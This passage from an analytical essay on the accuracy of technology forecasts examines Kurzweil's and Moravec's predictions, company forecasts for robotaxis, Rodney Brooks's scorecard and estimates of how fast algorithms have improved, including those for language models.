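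Kurzweil also used broad definitions. He counted his prediction that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery as true because some people pinned music players to their shirts. He also counted music players and cameras as portable computers without keyboards. Music players are technically computers, but Kurzweil had also written that people would typically carry at least a dozen computers linked in a network around the body. IEEE Spectrum reasonably doubts that many people did, even by the broadest definition.

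Predictions that came true late explain another part of the difference. Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would come true within a few years, reasoning that the book made predictions for decades, not single years. A ten-year forecast that comes true three years late has a ratio of actual to predicted time of 1.3, which would also pass Mullins's test. This allowance matters less than the definitions because only 12 of the 147 predictions needed it.

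Some of Kurzweil's complaints about critics were justified. One blogger had listed seven predictions that seemed wrong, and Kurzweil objected that the book contained more than a hundred. Volunteers who grade a complete list avoid that kind of selection, though they may be stricter than average or more interested in the subject. Armstrong suspected that most people's predictions from 1999 would have been much worse, and he didn't treat the poor 2019 result as a sign of unusual incompetence.

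Some forecasters grade themselves less generously. The annual State of AI Report, written by investors, has published predictions since 2018. It has graded 59 of them and counts 53% as hits, or 66% with partial credit. One hit was a 2020 prediction that the type of neural network behind language models would also lead in computer vision. Another was that the chip company Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm. That prediction was about a business deal, so a hit rate for "AI predictions" may have little to do with technical progress.

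### Which of the 2019 misses came true later

Some readers of *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* suspected that Kurzweil had been right about what would happen but wrong about when. One reader gave a 15% chance that the predictions were about ten years early, in which case most should be true in 2029, and a 25% chance that Kurzweil expected everything to happen twice as fast as it would, in which case the wait would be until 2039. Armstrong instead expected some predictions to be premature and others simply wrong.

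The predictions about conversation look much better in 2026 than they did in 2019. Kurzweil had written that people would be starting to form relationships with automated personalities and use them as teachers and companions. A few people were already doing so in 2019, but the practice became widespread only after chatbots based on large language models appeared in late 2022. If we date it to 2023, the ratio is 1.2, which is a much smaller delay than for the speech predictions for 2009.

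Kurzweil also expected most of the world's computation to go to massively parallel neural networks and to genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating evolution. Neural networks probably do use most of it now, because companies have bought so many AI chips, but genetic algorithms use very little.

The predictions about equipment have done less well since 2019. People still can't buy a virtual environment with a fully convincing sense of touch, and callers don't routinely appear as three-dimensional images. Kurzweil also expected electronic storage to replace rotating disks completely. Graders disagreed more about this prediction than about almost any other, perhaps because most new laptops no longer had disks while data centres still bought them in large numbers. Disk makers are still planning larger models. The book also predicted that carbon nanotube circuits would be common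 by 2019, but they are still experimental.

The software predictions therefore seem to be catching up faster than the hardware predictions, which fits the reversal view better than the folk claim. But these are only a few examples, and most of the equipment is unlike a computer chip. Armstrong also noticed that many of the predictions will stay true once they come true. Their scores should therefore rise with time even if Kurzweil had no special insight into timing.

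### Other futurists

Luu reviewed well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list before he looked at forecasters with better records. He put the accuracy of the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and that of the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. Kaku, like Kurzweil, assumed that computing would keep growing exponentially and made large promises about what that growth would achieve. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, often declared a trend important just before it ended. Well-known futurists may be poor evidence that people underestimate hardware, since several of them spent their careers predicting that its growth would transform everything.

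For comparison, Luu chose several people whose predictions he remembered as good. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%. Early leaders of Microsoft got the general picture very accurately, but their dates were too vague to score. Luu thinks they did better because they knew their industry in detail and learned from their mistakes. This is plausible, but choosing people already known for good predictions makes it hard to tell knowledge from luck. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making cautious predictions and betting against rash ones, so a high score doesn't necessarily show much foresight.

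### Time horizon and method

Larger samples make it possible to compare types of forecast. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. It used the rule described earlier, counting a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30% of its horizon. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, compared with 14% for longer forecasts.

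That 14% is far below Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76, mostly because the two studies score forecasts differently. If a forecast made in 1996 predicted a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2001, Kott and Perconti would give it full marks. Fye et al. would count it as a failure because the device appeared about 12 years before the earliest date their test accepts. Fye et al.'s rule is better for testing the folk claim because it penalises pessimism and optimism equally.

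Accuracy may not keep falling beyond ten years. Mullins later applied the same rule to forecasts on several subjects and found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. For technology alone the rate was 37%, more than twice the long-range figure in the earlier study. The choice of source documents can evidently change the result a great deal, so neither number is a reliable estimate of the general accuracy of long-range technology forecasts.

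Fye et al. found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the researchers couldn't explain why, and only time horizon and method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Mullins's larger 2012 study covered 2,092 forecasts and found that forecasters more often predicted events too late than too early, according to *Some historical evaluations of forecasting*. That could be because forecasters were pessimistic, or just because the study left out events that never happened.

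The results on forecasting method give some support to the forecast-type view. Fye et al. found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones. Expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods predicted timing better. This fits the RAND panel's forecast for translation, which was right about the event but decades too early.

In Mullins's later study, 48% of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. But the two methods were applied to different subjects, which weakens the comparison. Half of the 80 trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural populations, while all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's survey. Population growth is probably easier to predict than translation or fusion power, whatever the method.

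Two NASA documents from the 1970s allow a fairer comparison, since both were about space and mostly about hardware. In the one that used numerical trends, 19 of 28 forecasts (68%) succeeded, compared with 15 of 37 (41%) in the one that used trends without detailed numbers. If forecasts in both documents were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. One document's questions may have been easier than the other's, but the difference is in the direction expected under the forecast-type view.

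## Robots and self-driving cars

A robot that arrives later than forecast is evidence about the folk claim only if we know whether its hardware or its software caused the delay. In 1964 the RAND automation panel forecast dates for three kinds of machines that would move around by themselves.

| Item | Panel's median | Outcome used | Ratio of actual to predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rapid transit | 1974–1979 | 1981 | 1.1–1.7 |
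| Widespread robot services, including household servants | 1979–1990 | 2002 for vacuum cleaners, not by 2026 for general servants | 1.5–2.5, or at least 2.4 |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | 2025 | 1.3–2.3 |

Kobe, Japan, opened a driverless urban railway in 1981. The Roomba, the first robot vacuum cleaner to sell in large numbers, came out in 2002. Nobody has built automated highways, so the outcome used for driving is the year Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began taking passengers on ordinary freeways.

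Gordon and Helmer seem to have been less confident than their panel. They put household robots and completely automated highways in their sketch of the world in 2100, although the panel's medians for both were 2010 or earlier.

### Moravec's robot generations

The roboticist Hans Moravec published several timetables for general-purpose robots. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted four generations. Robots of 2000–2010 would follow fixed programs to clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook meals. Robots of 2010–2020 would learn from reward and punishment. Robots of 2020–2030 would rehearse tasks in a simulation before trying them, and robots of 2030–2040 would have most human abilities.

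| When Moravec wrote | General-purpose robot | Robot with human-level intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1998 | 2038 |
| 1991 | 2000–2010 | 2030–2040 |
| 1999 | 2010 | 2040 |
| About 2000 | 2020 | By mid-century |

The dates from Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind children*, are second-hand. A reader's review mentions the ten-year forecast for a home robot, and Kirkus Reviews quotes the fifty-year forecast for human intelligence. The later dates come from his article *Rise of the Robots* and the slides for his talk *Robots*.

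Between 1988 and 2000, Moravec postponed his forecast date for the general-purpose robot by 22 years, so by his own estimate it was further away in 2000 than in 1988. He postponed his date for human-level robots by much less. When Scientific American republished *Rise of the Robots* in 2008, the article still gave 2010 as the date for the first general-purpose robots.

In 1999 only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were working worldwide, and most of the largest class followed wires under the floor. By 2010 millions of homes had robot vacuum cleaners, but most of these moved around without a map. By 2020 many could map a home and empty their own dustbins, but they had no arms. No robot can yet do most simple chores, so the 1991 forecast has a ratio of at least 1.8 even if we use the end of Moravec's range.

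Moravec's forecast for the vacuum cleaner itself was more accurate. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* describes a small machine that would map its home in three dimensions, recharge itself and empty its dust at a docking station. The abstract of his talk predicted home vacuum robots around 2005, while the slides gave 2010. The Roomba came out before both dates, but machines much like the one he described became common only in the late 2010s. Similarly, crude machine translation arrived earlier than the RAND panels forecast, and good translation arrived later.

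Moravec wrote in 1999 that factory robots already had adequate arms but were held back by weak computers. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* partly explains why the computers were weak. Price-performance had improved for decades, but researchers used the gains to move from shared mainframes to cheaper personal machines, so the computers that controlled robots stayed at about one million instructions per second through the 1970s and 1980s. A forecaster could have predicted price-performance perfectly and still been wrong about how much computing power a robot would have.

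In 1991 Moravec predicted that this power would grow a thousandfold within a decade, to about a billion operations per second. The best desktop computers had roughly reached that speed by 1999, so E is about zero. By then Moravec had raised his requirement for a general-purpose robot to five billion instructions per second. Ordinary computers passed that speed in the 2000s, but general-purpose robots did not follow.

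Moravec had suggested a test of his own view: if robots had enough computing power to match a human or animal's whole brain but still lacked some of its skills, computers must be missing something else. By his own figures, robots failed that test at the level of a lizard. But he may have underestimated the computing power required. The computer that Tesla began putting in its cars in 2019 can do more than 100 trillion simple operations per second, about 20,000 times his figure, and Tesla's cars still needed human supervision years later. If driving needs that much computation, part of Moravec's error was about hardware requirements, even though he was right about hardware growth.

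### Why perception is harder than reasoning

Moravec is better known for Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is fairly easy to make computers reason at an adult level but very hard to give them a small child's ability to see and move. In the early 1970s, programs could solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only a complicated and unreliable machine to move the pieces.

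His explanation is evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. Perception feels easy because everyone can do it, but that feeling is a bad guide to how much work it takes to program.

This could explain why the high-IQ machine came before household robots, when the RAND panel had expected the opposite order. It also fits Herbert Simon's 1960 expectation that manual work on rough ground would be relatively hard to automate.

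The paradox means that "software" is too broad a category for the folk claim. We should expect forecasts about perception and movement to be much too optimistic, and forecasts about reasoning less so. Since the arrival of deep learning, recognising objects is probably no longer the main obstacle, but handling them is still difficult.

### Company forecasts for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars looked close because demonstrations had gone well. In 1995 Carnegie Mellon's Navlab V crossed the United States and, according to Moravec, drove itself more than 95% of the time with a laptop-class computer. Driverless cars finished a desert race in 2005 and drove through a mock city in 2007. But a human may have driven Navlab V for as many as 140 of its roughly 2,800 miles, and a driverless taxi has nobody to take over.

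Companies made many confident forecasts over the following decade. Five well-known ones are in the table.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: cars without steering wheels in ride services | 2016 | 2021 | Ford closed its main self-driving venture in 2022 | At least 2.0 |
| Lyft: most of its rides in self-driving cars | 2016 | 2021 | Not by late 2026 | At least 2.0 |
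| General Motors: driverless taxis in big cities | 2017 | 2019 | Paid rides in San Francisco in 2022 | 2.5 |
| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis, enough for a million rides a day | 2018 | 2022 | Not by late 2026 | At least 2.0 |
| Tesla: more than a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Not by late 2026 | At least 7.0 |

Tesla's ratio is large partly because the company was forecasting only a year ahead. Waymo's forecast is more informative, because Waymo missed its target by a wide margin even though it now leads the American market.

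A larger collection of predictions has the same result. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), reproduces a chart of 20 predictions by major executives as of 2017. (Fred Brooks, who wrote *No Silver Bullet*, is a different person.) Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true on time. Rodney Brooks says none had come true late, either. That may depend on his strict definition of self-driving, which excludes cars that get help from remote staff.

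These forecasters were raising money or trying to impress shareholders, so their forecasts probably overstate what engineers privately believed. But independent analysts could be just as bold. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX predicted that fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and at its current pace Waymo will drive roughly 130 million miles a year in California, its largest market, so this forecast will almost certainly fail too.

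### Driverless services in late 2026

Driverless taxis are an ordinary service in some places. Waymo reached 14 American cities when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The others are San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Nashville, Dallas, Orlando, Houston and San Antonio. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays estimates from Bloomberg that add up to more than 3,600 cars. In October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five of its markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

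Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, estimates from regulators' data that Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September. Even the national figure in Herger's headline, four million rides a month, would be only about 130,000 a day, or 13% of the capacity Waymo advertised in 2018.

The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) that Tesla runs taxis without a safety monitor in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla's operation is much smaller than Waymo's. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla had driven a million unsupervised miles by early September. Waymo covers that distance in California in about three days. Amazon's Zoox began 2026 with limited service in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Baidu and other companies have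 run driverless taxis in China.

Tesla has also missed its recent forecasts. In 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wanted the service to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year. It reached none of them in that time, but three of the six are among the seven cities listed above. Tesla may start selling the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, to customers before the end of 2026. Dow (2026) warns in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers wouldn't be able to use it.

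### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He gave most items a "no earlier than" year and some a "by" year, and marked a few "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. He updated the list again in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

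Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. But his method makes it easier for a sceptic to score well. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Only one of his 18 predictions about cars and related transport has a latest date. Brooks seems aware of this. He now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but expects to mark them as not wrong because of how he worded them.

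Brooks's clearest miss on cars was too pessimistic. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service that looked and felt like this in San Francisco by the start of 2025. If we date it to 2024, the ratio of actual to predicted time is at most 0.43. Brooks puts the service in a separate category for achievements that look like what companies promised but aren't, because remote staff advise the cars and Waymo sometimes chooses a different place to stop.

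Remote help does happen, but it may be rarer than he thought. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed it happened every few miles. California data for the third quarter show 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since staff could also respond to a car's request for help without the car stopping.

Brooks also predicted that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he already counts this as correct. Waymo would have to more than triple its 14 cities by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong. He has been less accurate about Tesla. His mid-2026 update said Tesla's taxis all had a human driver on board or in a car following behind. Bonk (2026) reported in August, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, that this no longer seemed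 true in Austin.

He was too hopeful about robots. He thought that by 2025 a laboratory might demonstrate a robot that could carry a package from a van to inside a front door, and by 2026 a robot that could get around almost any home. He had seen neither by mid-2026, and says that no robot can cope with a cluttered home that has even a single step. He gave 2028 as the earliest date for a robot that could help elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed, but now thinks it is much further away.

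Brooks's prediction about the next big thing in AI is harder to score. He predicted that something "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He counts large language models, which became famous in 2023 and depend on a method from 2017, as fulfilling the prediction, but he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. Language models are a form of deep learning, so he was right about the date but too pessimistic about how far the existing approach could go.

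He expected that by 2025 widely used programs would be able to hold a conversation without falling into repeated patterns or losing the long-term context. He graded this too optimistic because language models lack a proper memory, but he may have been too harsh. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations in 2024, so on a looser reading his date was about right.

Brooks's list has no item about programs that write software or solve hard mathematics problems, so some of the largest advances since 2018 can't count against him. Even with those advances left out, the physical robots he predicted came later than he hoped, while his predictions about conversation and the next big thing came true roughly on time. This pattern is closer to the reversal view than to the folk claim.

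### Humanoid robots

In July 2024 Musk predicted that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots working in its own factories in 2025. In January 2026 he told investors that the factories weren't yet using the robots to any significant extent. Brooks cites another chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. That forecast isn't due yet, but no earlier household technology has spread so quickly.

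Brooks lists the problems robots had in January 2026. Batteries lasted minutes instead of hours, robots that fell needed a person to pick them up, and companies planned to have remote workers control robots in customers' homes. Robots in promotional videos mostly gripped objects slowly between two fingers. He also quotes several heads of robot companies who told the Wall Street Journal that people expected too much.

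He has a commercial stake in the question, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. But he began building humanoids in 1992, and one of his earlier companies delivered thousands of them, with arms but no legs. He says his 1998 sales pitch was much the same as the one companies use now.

Moravec's hardware forecast for robots failed on battery life. In 1991 he calculated that lithium batteries, stronger magnets and composite materials could together produce a robot with roughly a person's size, weight, strength and endurance. Lithium batteries have since become much cheaper and lighter, but humanoids still can't work a shift on one charge.

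### What caused the delays

The causes that Moravec, Brooks and recent news reports give fall into three groups.

| Machine | Machinery | Programs | Safety, rules and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial mobile robots, 1990s | Weak computers | Confusion when a corridor was blocked or a marker moved | Expensive specialists to set up each route |
| Driverless taxis | Sensor prices, older car computers | Unusual situations, such as traffic lights without power | Safety incidents, permits, remote staff, trips without passengers |
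| Home and care robots | Hands and force sensing | Finding a way through clutter | Safe physical contact with frail people |
| Humanoids | Hands, batteries, falls | Handling objects without a remote operator | An emergency stop may make the robot fall on someone |

The clearest evidence on self-driving cars suggests that their failures come from software. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. They sent so many requests at once that cars waited in the road and blocked traffic, even though their sensors and motors were working. Brooks also describes a Waymo that tried three times to get past a delivery truck with a long load hanging off the back, when a human driver would have turned around.

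Hardware has caused some delay too. *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI, reports Musk's statement that a fault in an older Tesla chip left it with an eighth of the newer chip's memory bandwidth, when Tesla had planned for about a third. Roughly four million cars have the older chip. This is weak evidence about why Tesla was late, because companies have an interest in blaming a component.

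Safety is a separate obstacle because it takes time to show that even a good program is safe. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3/n per mile. American drivers cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet is at least as safe takes about 275 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12 years to drive that far. Waymo's California fleet could now cover the same distance in about two years.

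Rules and costs also slow the spread of self-driving cars. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 after safety incidents, and it needed state approval to expand in California. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles there in the third quarter without a passenger. General Motors closed its taxi company, Cruise, in 2024, about a year after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

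Robots and self-driving cars take longer to deploy than to demonstrate, partly because their software needs more work. Moravec found that customers rejected industrial robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, and were satisfied only after about six months without trouble. Most of the work of getting from one month to six is finding and fixing rare failures, and many of those are in the programs. Driverless trains also need safety approval and a lot of money, but they run on tracks where little else should be in the way, and they came only slightly later than the RAND panel expected. Rules and cost alone therefore probably don't explain why cars took so much longer.

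Cars thus give some support to the software half of the folk claim. The hardware half has less support, unless "hardware" means only computers. Moravec forecast computing power accurately, but he and others were too optimistic about robot hands, robot bodies and batteries. This fits the forecast-type view fairly well, since the accurate forecast was of a trend and the poor ones were mostly of milestones.

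People also misjudge other machinery in both directions. Brooks says he failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. Its total number of flights rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later, or 38% growth a year. But he also thought electric cars might reach 30% of American car sales by 2027, and critics called him a pessimist. In 2025 electric cars' share was below 8.5%.

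## How fast algorithms have improved

Nobody can say that forecasters expected too much of software without knowing how fast it actually improved. Late cars and robots are poor evidence about this, because the methods inside them may have improved enormously and still not been good enough to sell. Algorithmic efficiency is easier to measure. If researchers know how much computation the best method needed for a fixed result in two different years, the halving time, in which the required computation falls by half, is

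halving time = T × log 2 / log(C₁ / C₂)

where T is the time between the two years, C₁ is the computation needed in the earlier year and C₂ is the computation needed in the later one.

### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, as a fixed target. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They found how long later networks had to train to match that score, and calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the FLOP needed per image by the number of training images and the number of passes through them.

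EfficientNet, which came out in 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the images and did half as much computation on each pass. A 44-fold fall over seven years is about 5.5 halvings, or one roughly every 15 months, though Hernandez and Brown report 16 months.

Seemingly minor choices affect this result. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed out the rate at which the later networks were adjusted during training. This barely changed final accuracy, but it often made a network look two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's level.

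Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period, so the algorithms improved faster. Most of the researchers who discussed the 44-fold figure with Hernandez and Brown found it surprisingly high. This is only an informal impression, but it is some evidence for the reversal view because it implies that those researchers had expected a lower figure.

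The pace varied between tasks. The halving time was almost the same for a more accurate image network, at 17 months, but only about six months for translation. In 2017 the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computation.

Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and had clearly seen a lot of progress, so the average task in AI may have improved more slowly. But their method also misses some progress, because it starts counting only when someone achieves a result and leaves out whatever made that result possible. Nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2010 would have needed to match AlexNet.

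*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) instead used a statistical model of many networks and estimated a halving time of nine months. The 95% confidence interval runs from under four months to over 25, so efficiency could have grown by as little as 40% a year or as much as tenfold. The 16-month estimate is well inside the interval.

### Older algorithms

Bell and Gray remarked in 1997 that algorithms had been speeding up as fast as hardware, and for some problems they were roughly right. Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* examined fields including chess, Go and physics simulation. Hernandez and Brown quote her conclusion that in many of these fields the gains from algorithms were "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large" as the gains from hardware.

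These estimates took a lot of judgement. For chess, Grace used published figures for how much a doubling of computing speed improved play, and attributed the remaining improvement to software. She considered her results optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

The data are better for integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to each route. Robert Bixby, who ran the solver company Gurobi, tested successive commercial programs on 1,892 real problems using the same hardware. Hernandez and Brown calculate from his results that the programs doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. That compounds to a speedup of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold for hardware under Moore's law. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites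 a similar speedup of 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015.

Bixby had a commercial interest in showing fast progress, but the test stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds and recorded that as the time taken, which made the old programs look faster than they were.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later comparison by Thorsten Koch and colleagues, which found much slower progress. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made linear programming nine times faster and integer programming, which adds whole-number restrictions, 50 times faster. Hardware became 20 times faster over the same period.

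The table converts these results to halving times.

| Problem | Period | Gain from algorithms | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1988–1995 | More than 1,000-fold | Under 9 months |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 6 years |
| Integer programming | 1991–2015 | 780,000-fold | 15 months |
| Integer programming | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 3.4 years |
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 16 months |
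| Translation | 2014–2017 | 61-fold | 6 months |

The two figures for integer programming can both be right if most of the gain came in the 1990s. Koch and colleagues' averages also understate progress, since nobody can calculate a speed-up for a problem that the old program never finished. On one recent benchmark, 62% of the problems used to take more than 24 hours and now take 104 seconds on average. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speed-up since the early 2000s, including hardware, at three to six orders of magnitude, while Koch and colleagues' figures imply three.

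The slowdown in linear programming is a problem for the forecast-type view, which expects trend forecasts to have small errors. Someone in 2001 who assumed that the pace of 1988–1995 would continue until 2020 would have predicted a gain of more than 100 million-fold. The actual gain was nine-fold, so E is about −7. No hardware forecast in the record so far has an error close to that size. The comparison is crude, because the two studies used different test problems and nobody is known to have made this forecast, but it shows that algorithmic trends can also end abruptly.

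*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) describes a contest between old programs on a new computer and new programs on an old one. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. Three programs written between 1996 and 2003 ran on a 2019 computer, and three programs from 2016 and 2019 ran on a 1999 computer with less than a fifth of the clock speed and about 1% of the memory. Each program had 15 minutes per problem. Both groups solved similar numbers of problems, so two decades of software progress helped about as much as two decades of hardware progress. However, the organisers had avoided problems that were hopeless for old programs or old machines, which may have brought the scores closer together.

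In the broadest survey, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied more than 100 families of algorithms in 2021, all for problems that computer scientists considered important enough to work on. For problems with a million items, 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many others had stagnated. People who expected little from software would therefore have been right about many algorithms but badly wrong about others.

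Sherry and Thompson had to specify a problem size because better algorithms often save more on larger problems. A simple method of sorting n items takes about n² steps, while a good one takes about n log₂ n. The good method is about 100 times faster with 1,000 items and about 50,000 times faster with a million. The same issue is central to the dispute about language models.

### How Ho and colleagues measured language models

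Language models learn to predict the next word in a text. Retraining hundreds of old ones would be expensive, so Ho and colleagues estimated their efficiency statistically, mostly from published results.

They began with 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text and the loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. To keep a few teams from dominating the result, they used at most three models from any one paper in their main analysis.

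They then adapted a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the resources used in training:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and L₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The other letters are constants estimated from the data.

To add algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model or more text. They multiplied N by a factor that grows at a steady rate a each year, and D by one that grows at a rate b. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the savings multiply and the halving time is

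halving time = ln 2 / (a + b)

In a hypothetical example, if better methods double the effective size of a model every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12 months, the computation needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months.

Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the formula by checking how well each predicted models it hadn't been fitted to. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. The interval corresponds to growth of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year.

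If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods contributed as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computation would have. Physical computation contributed more, growing about a million-fold over the same years. Ho and colleagues warn that they didn't observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. The 22,000-fold figure comes from compounding a yearly rate, and the old methods may not have been able to reach recent results with any amount of computation.

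### Selection bias

The formula assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods in any given year, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories know how good their methods are before they decide how much data to use. A laboratory with excellent methods might beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and see no reason to use more. The models with the most data would then tend to have worse methods, so data would look less useful than it is. The formula would attribute some improvements that came from data to time, and therefore to algorithms.

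The bias could also go the other way, because the best laboratories might also have the most data. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when better methods were paired with less data and 16.5% when they were paired with more.

Experiments that keep the methods fixed and change only the resources give a value of about 0.37 for β, the constant that describes how much extra data helps. Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Their rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill's first guess is that this rate is about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to their whole estimate, the halving time would be more than six years and efficiency would have grown only 12% a year.

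This correction is probably much too large. Whitfill acknowledges that the two values of β could differ for many reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A later estimate by Whitfill and two colleagues is again about threefold a year, according to Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI. But its interval runs from twofold to 40-fold, so the agreement isn't very reassuring.

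### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together reduced computation only 7.9-fold. Adding rough estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test still gave a total gain of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

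Gundlach and colleagues propose that some improvements matter more as models grow. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They then extended these curves to 2023 computing budgets and split the total gain into three parts.

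| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The total amounts to growth of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, not far below Ho and colleagues' estimate. But two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more as computation grows, so much of the measured progress came from using existing inventions on bigger machines.

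*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, gives an example in which transformers have some advantage over LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and ten times that advantage at the scale of 2025. Ho and colleagues' method would record a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency even if nobody had improved transformers in between. The essay estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training text, the core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

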